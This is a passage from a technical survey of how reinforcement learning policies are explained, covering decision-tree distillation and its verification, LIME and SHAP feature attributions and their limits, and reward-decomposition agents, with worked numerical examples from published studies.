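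The paths helped the language model. A human expert graded its explanations for 20 states in which the exploring agents were pursuing a long-term goal. With paths, the model identified the strategy in 18 cases and the specific goal in 5. With raw sequences of states and actions, it identified the strategy in 8 and the specific goal in 1.

### Tests that the conclusion does not need

A path can also contain tests that make no difference to the tree's own output. Take a tree for "x₁ or x₂" that tests x₁ first. If x₁ = 1, it outputs 1. Otherwise it tests x₂ and outputs its value. For the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the path is "x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, output 1". The test on x₁ is redundant because x₂ = 1 is enough for an output of 1, but a reader could easily conclude that x₁ = 0 contributed to the output. If the tree tests x₂ first, the same problem occurs on the path for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

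Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that for some functions even the smallest tree has redundant tests. They also find redundant tests in trees from software designed to produce optimal sparse trees. One path in these trees tests five features, but two of the results, x₃ = 1 and x₅ = 1, are enough to guarantee the output. An earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), finds a redundant test on one of the three paths of a small tree in a machine learning textbook.

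A test on a path is redundant if, after it is removed, every leaf with a different output still contradicts at least one of the remaining tests. In the example, the only leaf with output 0 requires x₂ = 0, which contradicts the remaining test x₂ = 1. Izza and colleagues give algorithms that shorten a path in polynomial time, and in practice the running time is negligible.

The tree tests x₁, so the full path correctly records its computation, while the shortened path gives a sufficient reason for its output. The shortened path also covers more states, because "x₂ = 1, output 1" applies even when x₁ = 1, and those states belong to another leaf. If the tree matches the network poorly in that leaf, shortening the path turns a correct statement about the network into a false one.

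*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) prints a path for a spacecraft landing simulator that has a simpler redundancy. The path tests whether vertical velocity is at most −0.05, then whether angular velocity is at most 0.02, then whether vertical velocity is at most −0.1, and ends with "fire the main engine". Any state that passes the last test also passes the first. A more serious problem for a reader is that Qian and colleagues cut the printed trees to a depth of three but scored the full trees, so the full version of this path may include further tests and end in a different action.

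### High agreement, low return

Qian and colleagues trained policies with PPO, A2C and DQN, three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, on the landing simulator (LunarLander) and on two Atari games. They ran each policy for 1,000 episodes, fitted three kinds of surrogate to the visited states, and then let the surrogates act. In LunarLander, the surrogates earned these percentages of the original policy's return:

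| Original policy | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |

LunarLander gives penalties as well as rewards, so returns can be negative and the zero point is arbitrary. The figure of 45.6 percent therefore does not measure how much of the policy's behaviour the tree reproduces. The tree chose the same action as the DQN policy in 78.0 percent of states. Logistic regression matched the policy in only 73.0 percent of states, but its return was more than four times the tree's.

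With 78 percent agreement per decision and independent errors, the chance of ten decisions without a mismatch is 0.78¹⁰, or about 8 percent. Each mismatch can lead the lander into states outside the training data. Qian and colleagues fitted the trees only to states from the original policies' episodes, without a DAgger loop, which may explain part of the loss, though they did not test this. Another possibility is that a tree of reasonable size cannot approximate these policies well, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that distilled trees perform poorly in such cases.

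Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary diagnostic because the two diverge. That makes sense for someone who plans to run the surrogate, but agreement should be the main measure when the goal is to explain the original policy. A copy that gets almost twice the DQN policy's return must act differently from it in states that matter.

The Atari results look better, with trees that keep between 98.9 and 102.7 percent of the return of the PPO and DQN policies in RoadRunner and match it almost exactly in MsPacman. These trees test 16 numbers that a convolutional network computes from the screen, so a path reads "F13 > 0.81, F7 ≤ 1.97, F11 ≤ 20.08" and leaves out how the network gets from pixels to those numbers. The A2C policies took the same action at every step in both games, and the tree for such a policy is a single leaf with perfect agreement. (Qian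 and colleagues also had 50 people follow a MsPacman tree by hand, but scored them against the tree's outputs and not the policy's.)

A tree's perfect return can also be weak evidence of how a neural network does the task, because the task may need only one comparison. Bastani and colleagues found that a tree with a single test earned the maximum score on a version of cart-pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright while moving to the right.

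### Constant actions inside each leaf

For continuous actions, a standard tree is also limited because its output is constant inside each leaf and jumps at the border, while a network's output usually changes gradually. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, measured the effect of this on a cart-pole task with forces between −3 and 3. They distilled a TD3 policy into a tree of depth seven, which has at most 128 leaves and so can output at most 128 different forces. Instead of using DAgger, they added random noise to the original policy's actions so that the training data would include recoveries from near-failures.

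The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, matching the original policy's perfect score. But it did so by rapidly switching the direction of the force, while the original policy applied smooth, damped corrections. This switching is expected when each leaf outputs a constant force. A smooth policy's force shrinks towards zero as the pole approaches upright. If the leaves on either side of upright have forces of, say, +0.5 and −0.5, the tree pushes the pole past the balance point until it crosses a threshold, then pushes it back. Al-Tamari and Kadour report a swing of about ±0.5 radians inside a failure limit of ±0.209 radians. These figures can't both be right, so the size of the oscillation is unclear.

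A path in such a tree can give roughly the right force for a state and still misrepresent how the force would change if the state changed. When the pole angle increases slightly, the original policy's force changes slightly, but the tree's force stays constant within a leaf and jumps at its edge. Smaller leaves reduce the error but make the tree much larger. To imitate a policy for HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 9,757 nodes, which had a return of 4,014 compared with the network's 4,189.

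Al-Tamari and Kadour kept their tree shallow by giving it an extra feature, "pole urgency", which is the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity. A single test on this sum replaces a series of tests on angle and angular velocity separately. The network doesn't receive the sum as an input. Its hidden units could compute something similar, since each takes a weighted sum, but the tree would work equally well if they did not.

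### What a proof about the tree covers

The strongest practical argument for trees is that software can prove properties of them. Bastani and colleagues built a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off the walls and the player must never miss it. The motion is piecewise linear and a tree's regions are boxes, so the claim "the player never loses" can be written as a formula made of linear inequalities. A solver searches for a starting state that violates the formula. If none exists, the claim holds for every permitted start, which no number of test games could establish.

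The tree that Bastani and colleagues distilled had 31 nodes and, like the network it imitated, played perfectly in simulation. The solver still found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree loses, because the paddle oscillates there and can miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, though the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether it has others. They repaired the tree by adding one node at the top and then proved that it never loses. The proof applies to the repaired tree if it is deployed, but not to the original network.

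A proof can transfer if the tree and the network disagree rarely enough. Start both from the same state. They follow the same course until the first step at which they would choose different actions. If they disagree on a share ε of steps, the chance of any disagreement within H steps is at most Hε. So if the tree reaches a forbidden state with probability p, the network does so with probability at most

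p + Hε.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) state this bound for drones that search a grid for targets and send each other messages. Their trees have about 1,800 leaves per drone at depth 15 and agree with the networks on 97.9 percent of decisions. Over 200 steps, the added term is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is above 1 and so places no limit on a probability. The trees' verified collision risk for five drones is 0.3 percent. The bound would guarantee a risk below 1 percent for the networks only if they and the trees disagreed on at most one step in about 28,600, where a disagreement by any drone counts. Even perfect agreement on the 20,000 decisions in the held-out test set would not establish a rate that low.

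Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes, and collisions occurred in 0.2 percent of episodes. The networks and the verified model differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on the safety properties compared, but the networks found all the targets in 48.2 percent of episodes, against 43.8 percent in the verified model. Farooq and Iqbal describe the safety gaps as within 95 percent confidence intervals, but each gap in their table is larger than the margin beside it, so these gaps are probably real, though small.

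These simulations estimate the networks' collision risk without the trees. The trees help engineers look for causes, because they can trace the paths that end in collision-prone leaves. The choice of features makes this harder. A drone senses targets only within a distance of 2, but 18 percent of the trees' splits test the true distance to the nearest target. At longer range, the network must be responding to something else, perhaps a message or its memory of earlier steps. When the trees used only the drones' raw observations, agreement was only 78.2 percent, though part of that drop comes from leaving out the messages, which the networks receive.

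Checking one leaf at a time connects a path to the network more directly. When the tree's features are also the network's inputs, the leaf is a box in the network's input space, and a verifier can search the box for a state where the network takes an action other than the leaf's. If it finds none, the path is an exact rule for the network's output throughout the box. But this requires verifying the network, which the tree was supposed to make unnecessary. Bastani and colleagues ran a very similar check on a Pong network with seven inputs, searching for the largest box around a state in which the action stays the same. The search took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and had not finished after an hour for a fifth.

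## Sparse feature lists from local linear models

A sparse linear model lists a few features of one input with their weights, for example "pedestrian +0.5, red light +0.5". The best-known method for producing such lists is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME only needs to query the original model, so it also works on a policy's action scores, although it was designed for classifiers.

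### How LIME builds a list

LIME describes the input as a row of switches, one for each part that a person would recognise, such as a word in a text or a patch of similar pixels in an image. For the input itself, every switch is on. The method then goes through these steps:

1. Turn off a random selection of switches and build the matching input, with those words deleted or those patches greyed out.
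2. Query the original model on the changed input.
3. Give the sample a weight that falls with its distance from the explained input.
4. After a few thousand samples, fit a linear model with at most K non-zero coefficients.

Let x be the explained input, z a changed input and z′ its row of switches, written as ones and zeros. LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

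D is a distance, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weights fall. Ω(g) is zero if g has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly takes too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with the lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and then refit the coefficients by least squares.

Suppose a driving policy outputs 1 (brake) if there is a pedestrian, a red light or both, and 0 otherwise. The explained input has both. The samples cover the four combinations equally often, and D² is the number of switches turned off. A sample with one switch off has weight w = exp(−1/σ²), and the sample with both off has weight w². The fit gives each feature the coefficient w/(1 + w):

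| Bandwidth σ | Coefficient of each feature |
|---|---|
| very large | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |

With a wide bandwidth, the coefficients also reflect what the policy does when both features are missing. With a narrow one, the fit mostly compares the input with samples that lack only one feature, and the policy still brakes on those samples. Each coefficient is correct for its own weighting, but someone who sees only the 0.02 could conclude that the policy ignores pedestrians.

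The switches also limit what can appear on the list. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches can explain the label. The researchers also concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear close to the input.

Lists of this kind can still help people find suspicious features. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. The list for one post contained "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group, so a classifier could learn to treat the word as evidence of that group.

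### What the coefficients measure for numerical features

For numerical data, such as a policy's state, LIME's standard software splits each feature's range into four bins that hold equal numbers of training records. To draw a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature and then a value inside that bin. A feature's switch is on if its sampled value falls in the same bin as its value in the explained input. With many samples and no penalty on the coefficients, each feature's coefficient is therefore the weighted average output for samples inside that bin minus the weighted average output for samples outside it.

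The coefficient can differ from the function's slope, even in sign. For example, if f(x) = x and x is spread evenly between 0 and 4, the bins are 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. For an input at 1.9, the average output is 1.5 inside the bin and about 2.17 outside it, so the coefficient is −0.67. For an input at 2.1, it is +0.67. The slope of f is 1 at both inputs. The negative coefficient correctly shows that values between 1 and 2 give lower outputs on average than values elsewhere, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know how increasing x changes the output.

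*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the coefficients for a version of LIME that measures distance between the actual feature values. It assumes a linear model, normally distributed samples and no penalty. With many samples, each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, and features that the model doesn't use get zero. But the constant of proportionality differs between features. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, the two slopes are equally steep, but with a bandwidth of 1 the coefficients were 11.4 and −4.1.

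At a bandwidth of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was zero because the weighted samples were centred on the middle of x₂'s bin, so x₂ had the same average inside the bin as outside. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that the surrogate's output at the explained input generally differs from the model's, even though the model is linear.

Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), covers the default software and non-linear models. It again assumes many samples, along with continuous features and no cap on the length of the list. The explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into, so it can change completely when the input crosses into another bin. For models built from rectangular regions, such as decision trees, the coefficients can contain misleading artefacts. But features the model doesn't use still get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Under these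 conditions, a coefficient clearly different from zero is good evidence that the model uses the feature, while a coefficient of zero is weak evidence that it doesn't. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that the lists are meaningful for linear models and simple trees.

*GLIME* (2023) proves how many samples are enough for LIME's coefficients to settle. This number grows at least 16-fold with each added switch, and halving the bandwidth from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. LIME may need far fewer samples in practice, because the proof doesn't show that this many are necessary. Still, a small coefficient from a single run may be noise, and checking this by rerunning LIME with fresh samples takes little compute.

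### Why a used feature can be missing from the list

A linear fit can miss a feature if its effect changes direction within the sampled region. For example, a linear surrogate could be fitted to f = x₁·x₂ around (0, 0) using four equally weighted samples at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The outputs are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The average output is 0 both when x₁ = 1 and when x₁ = −1, so the fitted slope for x₁ is zero. The same holds for x₂. The feature list is therefore empty, although the model uses both inputs. Any set of samples that is symmetric around (0, 0) in each input gives the same result. Around (2, 3), the same offsets would give slopes of 3 and 2, which are the model's true slopes there.

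In this example, the surrogate's R² is zero, so a reader who checks it will know that something is wrong. But if another feature dominates, R² can be high even though the surrogate misses the interaction. For f = 10x₃ + x₁·x₂, with all three inputs at ±1, the term 10x₃ accounts for 100 of the 101 units of variance. The surrogate lists only x₃ and has an R² of 0.99. If x₁ and x₂ later reach 10, their product adds 100 to the output, as much as raising x₃ by 10 would.

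The cap on the list's length is a simpler cause of missing features. The default limit is six, according to *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022). If a model adds up ten features with equal weight, the list will omit four of them, and sampling noise determines which.

A sparse list can also omit a feature the policy uses if that feature is correlated with another. For example, a policy might average the readings of the two speed sensors, which agree in every visited state. If the samples come from visited states, a list with only one sensor can have no error, so a method that favours short lists will leave the other out. LIME's default sampling varies each feature separately and would identify both, but only by querying the policy on states outside the visited ones.

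*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features one by one can fail even for extremely simple functions if just one group of features is correlated. It also gives a positive result for scores assigned to whole groups. For the two sensors, a group score would assign importance to "speed" without identifying which reading the policy relies on.

### How the neighbourhood changes the answer

The samples and their weights define LIME's neighbourhood, but the feature list doesn't show how large that neighbourhood is, unlike the anchor rules that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed later. In an early critique, *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) observed that LIME samples the whole input space and relies on the weights to make the fit local. They trained a classifier on two interlocking crescents of points and used LIME to explain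 three predictions in different places. The classifier's boundary ran in different directions near the three points, but LIME's straight boundaries all had similar slopes because features that matter everywhere had hidden the ones that mattered locally.

Laugel and colleagues instead sampled around the nearest point in the other class. They scored each surrogate by how well it ranked one of the classifier's classes above the other in a small ball around the explained input, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average score rose from 0.67 for LIME to 0.85 on credit data, and from 0.64 to 0.79 on news data. Narrowing LIME's bandwidth raised the scores only to 0.70 and 0.67. Sampling around the other class also changes what the surrogate explains, from what affects the output near the input to what separates the input from that class. For a policy, this suits someone who wants to know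 why it braked rather than steered.

Narrowing the bandwidth can even leave the explanation with no features. Gaudel and colleagues explained one wine sample with three bandwidths. LIME ranked the features differently at 100 than at the default of 0.75, and at 0.1 every coefficient was zero. LIME draws its samples without regard to the bandwidth, so at 0.1 nearly all the weight was on the explained input itself, a single point that a constant fits perfectly.

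Their method, S-LIME, draws samples whose distance from the input matches the bandwidth. As the bandwidth shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient of a smooth model. Decision trees and random forests have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so for these models a narrow S-LIME list is accurate and useless. Gaudel and colleagues also tested both methods on logistic regressions, where they knew which features were important:

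| Dataset | Method | R² | Share of important features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | LIME | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Diabetes | S-LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| COMPAS | S-LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On these simple models, the surrogate with the better fit also gave the better feature list, and Gaudel and colleagues recommend using R² to guide the choice of bandwidth. But on the diabetes data, LIME had an almost perfect R² and still missed one in eight important features. The best bandwidth also depends on the input. For three inputs to a deep network, the best values were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

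### What a lower error gains

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the many variants of LIME. One variant, introduced in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025), replaces the linear formula with a spline, a weighted sum of hinge functions such as max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x). Each hinge function is flat on one side of a threshold t and slopes on the other, so the spline can bend. The method samples from a ball around the explained input, a technique taken from LEMON, an earlier method that fits a linear model.

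Shrestha and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets, three kinds of classifier and six bandwidths, and measured the error on 50,000 synthetic samples around each input. The spline's error was 32 percent lower than LEMON's on average, and about 65 percent lower than LIME's. LEMON's error was 47 percent lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement over LIME came from the sampling. The spline helped most with random forests. For a neural network on the diabetes data at LIME's default bandwidth, it only reduced LEMON's error from 0.145 to 0.139. For the network on the breast cancer data, the spline's error was 0.287, higher than LEMON's 0.228.

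A lower error doesn't by itself mean that the list better identifies which features change the output when someone changes them. The average error can be small because one strong feature dominates, as x₃ did above, and several different lists can fit correlated samples equally well. Shrestha and colleagues did not test whether the classifiers used the listed features.

Converting the spline to a feature list can also lose information. Shrestha and colleagues use each hinge function's coefficient as its contribution, then aggregate the contributions for each feature. For example, the spline max(0, p) − max(0, −p) exactly equals the model f(p) = p and has coefficients +1 and −1. If aggregating means adding, the model's only feature gets a score of zero, even though the surrogate has no error. Adding the absolute values would give 2, twice the true slope.

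### Shapley values divide up an output

Another common kind of feature list uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, applies them to models. The calculation starts from a baseline input and switches the features one at a time to their values in the explained input. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it is switched, averaged over all possible orders. The values add up to the output for the explained input minus the output for the baseline. If the baseline is a set of inputs, such as the training data, the average output over that set replaces the single baseline output.

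Shapley values divide the difference between two outputs among the features, but they do not give a rule for nearby inputs. For example, let f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Switching either feature to 1 first leaves the output at 0, and switching the other then raises it to 1. Each feature comes last in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. With (1, 0) as the baseline, x₁ already has its final value, so it gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. In both cases, raising x₁ from 1 to 2 while x₂ stays at 1 raises the output by 1, which a reader would not expect from a Shapley value of 0.5 or 0.

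LIME and SHAP lists are easy to confuse because KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, also fits a weighted linear model to on-off variables. Garreau and von Luxburg identify two main differences: KernelSHAP weights the samples differently and doesn't use bins. Gaudel and colleagues call the methods complementary because LIME roughly approximates a gradient, while SHAP explains a difference from a baseline. This may partly explain why Poyiadzi and colleagues got conflicting lists from LIME and KernelSHAP for the same prediction.

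For images the contrast is weaker. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch. Integrated gradients average the model's slope for each feature along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiply that average by the feature's change from the baseline. A LIME list for an image can therefore depend on the grey that replaces the missing patches.

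### What attributions alone cannot reveal

Any method whose scores add up to the difference from a baseline has a further problem, which a model with a single feature makes easy to see. There, the feature has to receive the whole difference. Suppose the explained input is x = 0 and the baseline is x = −2, and compare two models:

- Model A outputs x for x ≥ −1, and −1 for smaller x.
- Model B outputs −x for x ≥ −1, and 2x + 3 for smaller x.

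Both models output 0 at x = 0 and −1 at x = −2, so the feature gets a score of +1 in both. But near x = 0, raising x raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get alone. The theorem mainly assumes two things. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with a piecewise linear function outside it, as ReLU networks can.

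Someone might use the scores to decide between two behaviours, such as whether the output rises or falls with a feature, or whether it responds to the feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case, this is no better than guessing at random. They mention a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival, an inference that is not valid in general.

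Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case, which may not represent the models people train. They showed that, under mild conditions on the baseline, the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is random. They also trained ten neural networks for each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing at deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

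The theorem does not apply to LIME or to plain gradients, because they are not complete. The attributions are still reliable for linear models, and the gradient still gives the right answer for very small changes to the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times on inputs that differ in the relevant way. This takes more computation and is less convenient than having one list for every purpose.

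### Equally accurate models with different lists

A Rashomon set is a group of different models that predict the same data about equally well. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15 percent of the lowest. This left 16 models of Californian house prices and 27 of wine quality. They then changed individual features and compared each model's responses with its SHAP and LIME lists.

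With SHAP, 10 to 12 percent of model pairs disagreed on the most important feature. In about 70 percent of those disagreements, the models' responses did not differ in the way the lists implied. With LIME, hardly any pairs disagreed. Either one feature dominates in all of these models, or LIME hides the differences between them. Spieker and colleagues do not settle which, so agreement between LIME lists does not show that the models work alike.

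Between 26 and 33 percent of the features at the bottom of the lists, with scores near zero, still shifted the prediction or the explanation by more than the tolerance, so a low score did not reliably mean that a feature was irrelevant. Because the measure counts either kind of shift, the share that affected predictions may be smaller.

More training data can bring the lists closer together. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared SHAP values across well-performing models on five datasets. The values varied widely with fewer than 128 training samples and gradually converged with more. Agreement among models is useful for learning about the data, but it is weaker evidence about one particular policy, which may rely on a different feature from the other models.

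## Value decompositions: parts the agent learned and parts fitted afterwards

A value decomposition divides the reward an agent expects among types of reward, whereas a feature list divides an output among the inputs. For example, the explanation for braking might read "safety +5, speed −2". Some agents compute these numbers as a step in making a decision, while for others a researcher fits them after training, and the resulting chart looks the same in both cases.

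### Splitting the action value

Many reinforcement learning agents estimate the action value Q(s, a), the expected total reward from action a onwards, which VIPER uses to weight states. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, then

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring.

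The reward at each step is often a sum already. LunarLander, the landing simulator, adds a bonus for landing, a penalty for crashing, fuel costs and several shaping rewards, which encourage progress such as slowing down. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so Q splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₘ(s, a),

where Qᵢ counts only rewards of type i. The equation holds only if every component refers to the same policy, and some training methods break this condition. The parts are types of reward, unlike in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which uses features of the state.

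Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, explain a preference between two actions by subtracting one action's components from the other's. Suppose a driving agent prefers braking to swerving, with these differences:

| Reward type | Braking minus swerving |
|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | +4 |
| Keeping in lane | +3 |
| Low noise | +1 |
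| Travel time | −5 |
| Brake wear | −1 |

Braking wins by 2. To shorten the list, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. It starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. The disadvantages add up to 6, so the set is collisions and lane keeping, which add up to 7. The explanation then adds the fewest disadvantages that make every member of this set necessary. Without lane keeping, the set adds up to only 4, which travel time alone outweighs. The result is "collisions and lane keeping, despite travel time", which leaves out noise and brake wear.

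If the five numbers are right, this short list proves that braking scores higher than swerving. But it can't show where the numbers came from. (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*, tested bar charts of reward components on non-experts.)

### Agents that act on the sum

Juozapaitis and colleagues train an agent that keeps a separate Qᵢ for each reward type and takes the action with the highest sum. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the algorithm finds the action a⁺ with the highest sum in s′. It then moves each Qᵢ(s, a) towards

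rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a⁺).

All components use the same a⁺, so they all evaluate the same policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each component converges to its true value under the optimal policy if the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof doesn't cover the version with neural networks.

Such an agent computes the components itself, so a chart of them exactly describes its last step, in which it adds them up and compares the sums. The chart doesn't show how the network computes each component from the state.

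In LunarLander, Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that the shaping rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad almost entirely determined the agent's choices, even near the ground, where they expected the crash penalty to matter most. The crash penalty can have little effect on this comparison even if the agent has learned to avoid crashes. Each component is calculated on the assumption that the agent follows its policy after the action in question, so if a competent policy can recover from either action, the crash components are nearly equal and cancel out.

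*Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) confirms by experiment that the components drive the agent's choices. The agent played Coup, a card game in which players may claim to hold cards they don't have. It learned separate values for winning, challenging, lying successfully and baiting opponents into false challenges, then multiplied each value by a weight and added the results. During training, winning had a weight of 1 and the others 0. Keane and colleagues then varied the weight on lying between −5 and 5 without further training, and simulated 5,000 games at each setting. At a weight of 1, up to 70 percent of the agent's actions were lies and it won less often. Negative weights brought lying close to zero and barely changed the win rate.

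Before the researchers changed the weight, the lying component had no effect on any decision. The agent still lied sometimes, presumably because lying helps it win, and the winning component included that benefit. A component's name therefore identifies a reward, not a behaviour. The components also become out of date when the weights change, because the agent learned them for the policy it followed in training.

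### When each component assumes its own policy

An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), also chooses actions using a sum of components, but it trains each component as if the agent would go on to pursue only that type of reward. Suppose a road forks, with gold worth 10 at the end of one branch and treasure worth 10 at the end of the other, and the agent only has time for one. The gold component gives the fork a value of 10 because it is trained as if the agent will turn towards the gold, and the treasure component also gives it 10, as if the agent will turn the other way. The sum is 20, although no policy can collect more than 10, so the agent will choose this road over one that guarantees 15.

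Each component is the correct value of a policy that the agent doesn't follow. Without discounting or chance events, the separate best values add up to 20 (10 + 10), while the best value of the summed reward is 10. The first quantity can never be lower than the second, so HRA tends to overestimate.

Juozapaitis and colleagues observed this in a small grid world. The HRA agent reached the cell below a treasure worth 15, then walked into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and the gold component still predicted that the agent would collect gold later. The chart for this agent shows a "gold" reward for hitting the wall. The agent did add that number in its computation, but the number wrongly predicts what the agent will collect.

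A milder mismatch arises if the components evaluate the training policy, which includes random exploratory moves, but the agent later acts without those moves. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that this can make explanations unintuitive. In the grid world, however, the components of such an agent still came close to the true values.

### Components that only train an actor

An agent with continuous actions can't compare every action's sum. Many such agents have an actor network that chooses the action and a critic network that estimates Q and is used to train the actor. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) adapts soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm of this kind. In the adapted version, SAC-D, the critic has one output per reward type and one for SAC's bonus for keeping actions varied. Training pushes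 the actor towards actions with a higher weighted sum of these outputs.

After training, the actor computes its action from the state alone. Deleting the critic or reweighting its components would not change the agent's behaviour unless the actor were trained again. The components therefore explain what training pushed the actor towards. They are weaker evidence about a single action than they would be in an agent that adds them up to decide. A researcher can check whether they fit the actor's choice in a given state by searching for an action whose components have a clearly higher sum. If one exists, the components can't explain why the actor chose as it did.

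MacGlashan and colleagues have evidence that components affect what the actor learns. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling outweighed the reward for moving forward, so the robot often stood still. When they started the penalty at a hundredth of its normal weight and raised it gradually, the robot made more progress early on.

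MacGlashan and colleagues also measure how strongly each component influences an action. One could remove the component and see how far the best action moves. They instead measure how much removing it changes the slope of the total with respect to the action, which takes less computation. Because the total is a sum, this change is just the steepness of the component itself at the chosen action.

The substitute can give a very different answer. Suppose the action a lies between −1 and 1, and the two components are −9(a − 1)² and −(a + 1)². Their sum is highest at a = 0.8, where the first component has a slope of +3.6 and the second a slope of −3.6, so each gets half of the influence. But removing the first component would move the best action by 1.8, to −1, while removing the second would move it by only 0.2, to 1. At any smooth peak inside the permitted range, the slopes sum to zero, so with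 two components the substitute always gives them equal influence.

A critic's components can also be wrong without much effect on the actor. In LunarLander, SAC-D sometimes predicted a positive value for the crash penalty, which can only be negative. Forcing the correct sign made the predictions easier to interpret but didn't change how well the policy learned.

*Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) links the actor and the critic more tightly. Both are weighted sums of K parts and share the same K weights, so the weights are used to compute the action itself. However, training shapes the parts freely, and they don't correspond to reward types, so none of them is labelled "safety". The actor's parts and the critic's parts are also separate functions, so sharing weights doesn't guarantee that the actor picks the action the critic values most.

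### Splitting a total after training

Most trained agents have learned only the total. Suppose such an agent values going left at 10 and going right at 8, and a researcher wants to know how much of each value is due to safety and how much to speed. Two possible answers are:

| Split | Left: safety + speed | Right: safety + speed | Left's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 + 3 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | safety +3, speed −1 |
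| B | 2 + 8 = 10 | 5 + 3 = 8 | safety −3, speed +5 |

In split A, left wins on safety despite being worse for speed, and in split B it wins on speed despite being worse for safety. Both splits reproduce the agent's values exactly, as do infinitely many others, because any amount added to one component can be subtracted from the other. A single query to the policy was enough to find the right rule in the case of the two speed sensors, but no query to the agent can identify the right split here because the agent returns only the total.

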